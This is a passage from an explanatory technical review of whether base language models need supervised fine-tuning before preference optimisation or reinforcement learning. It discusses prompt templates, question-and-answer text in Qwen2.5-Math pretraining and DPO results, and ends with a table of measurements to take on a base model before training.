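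The template also affected how much the model had to learn from the training questions. With DeepSeek's template, which suited the Qwen model poorly, training on a narrow set of questions led to lower accuracy than training on a broader set. With Qwen's own template, training on easy GSM8K problems alone nearly doubled accuracy on the harder benchmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude that easy problems were enough to strengthen reasoning the model could already do.

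### Question-and-answer text in pretraining

A base model could learn to answer questions from pretraining documents that contain questions followed by answers. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer data from chat models in its pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that each question and its answer formed one continuous text. If so, the usual next-token objective would train the model to predict the answers, as SFT does, and would differ mainly in also training it to predict the questions. Their evidence for this format is indirect and consists mostly of the model's unusually good results without a template.

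Reinforcement learning alone only slightly improved Llama-3.2-3B, a base model that was weak at mathematics. A version with further pretraining on mathematical web text was then trained for two more epochs on questions joined with their answers. Reinforcement learning worked much better on the models with this extra pretraining.

However, the mathematical web text also helped without the added questions and answers. The second dataset added both more mathematics and a new format, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would use the same problems and solutions twice, once as questions followed by answers and once rewritten as ordinary prose.

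This evidence covers one family of models from 2024 and one small Llama model. It makes instruction-like text in the pretraining data a plausible explanation for Qwen's results, but it can't show how common such text is in the pretraining data of newer base models.

### Do these successes refute the need for instruction-following?

Not every model needs a separate SFT stage, since KTO on the larger Llama models and reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3-Base both worked without one. But the evidence doesn't refute the narrower claim that a model must be able to answer requests before preference pairs can reliably improve its answers. GPT-2 didn't need that ability for a two-way choice, ORPO taught it through imitation, and DeepSeek-V3-Base could already answer requests when given a suitable prompt.

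In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO improved base Llama 3.1 8B's answers to engineering questions. This result is harder to explain, because the DPO loss has no imitation term and the task required written answers. The base model already won more than half of its comparisons with human-written references, so it could probably answer many of the questions before DPO, but this explanation was formed after the result was known.

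The narrower claim cannot be tested if any success counts as proof that the model could already follow instructions, so researchers have to measure that ability before training and use it to predict which models will improve. The claim would be wrong if a model that almost never answers under any template improved as much from DPO as one that usually answers.

### What to measure before training

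The methods in these studies suggest four measurements for any base model:

| Measurement | How to make it | What to try if the result is low |
|---|---|---|
| Answering rate | Ask several hundred questions under each possible template and count the responses that try to answer | Another template, a short SFT stage or a loss with an SFT term |
| Stopping rate | Count the answers that end before the length limit without starting a new question | SFT on examples that end with the end-of-response token |
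| Readable answers | Count the responses from which the scorer can extract an answer | A clearer prompt, worked examples or SFT on the format |
| Success within several attempts | Sample 8 or 16 responses per problem and count the problems with at least one correct response | Easier problems or SFT on the task |

With 500 questions, an answering rate of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is precise enough to choose between templates that differ clearly. The last measurement needs problems with open answers, because on questions with four options, a model that guesses at random finds the correct one within eight attempts 90% of the time.

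How often the base model succeeds within several attempts matters most for online training. How often it answers and how often it stops are more relevant for DPO on a fixed set of pairs, where another model usually supplies the good responses.

Developers should also record the base model's benchmark accuracy under the best template, so they can tell a later decline from a lack of improvement.

None of these studies shows how high the rates must be before SFT becomes unnecessary. When the measurements are borderline, a developer can run a pilot of preference optimisation twice on about 1,000 preference pairs, once from the base model and once after SFT on a few hundred examples, and compare both results with the original scores.
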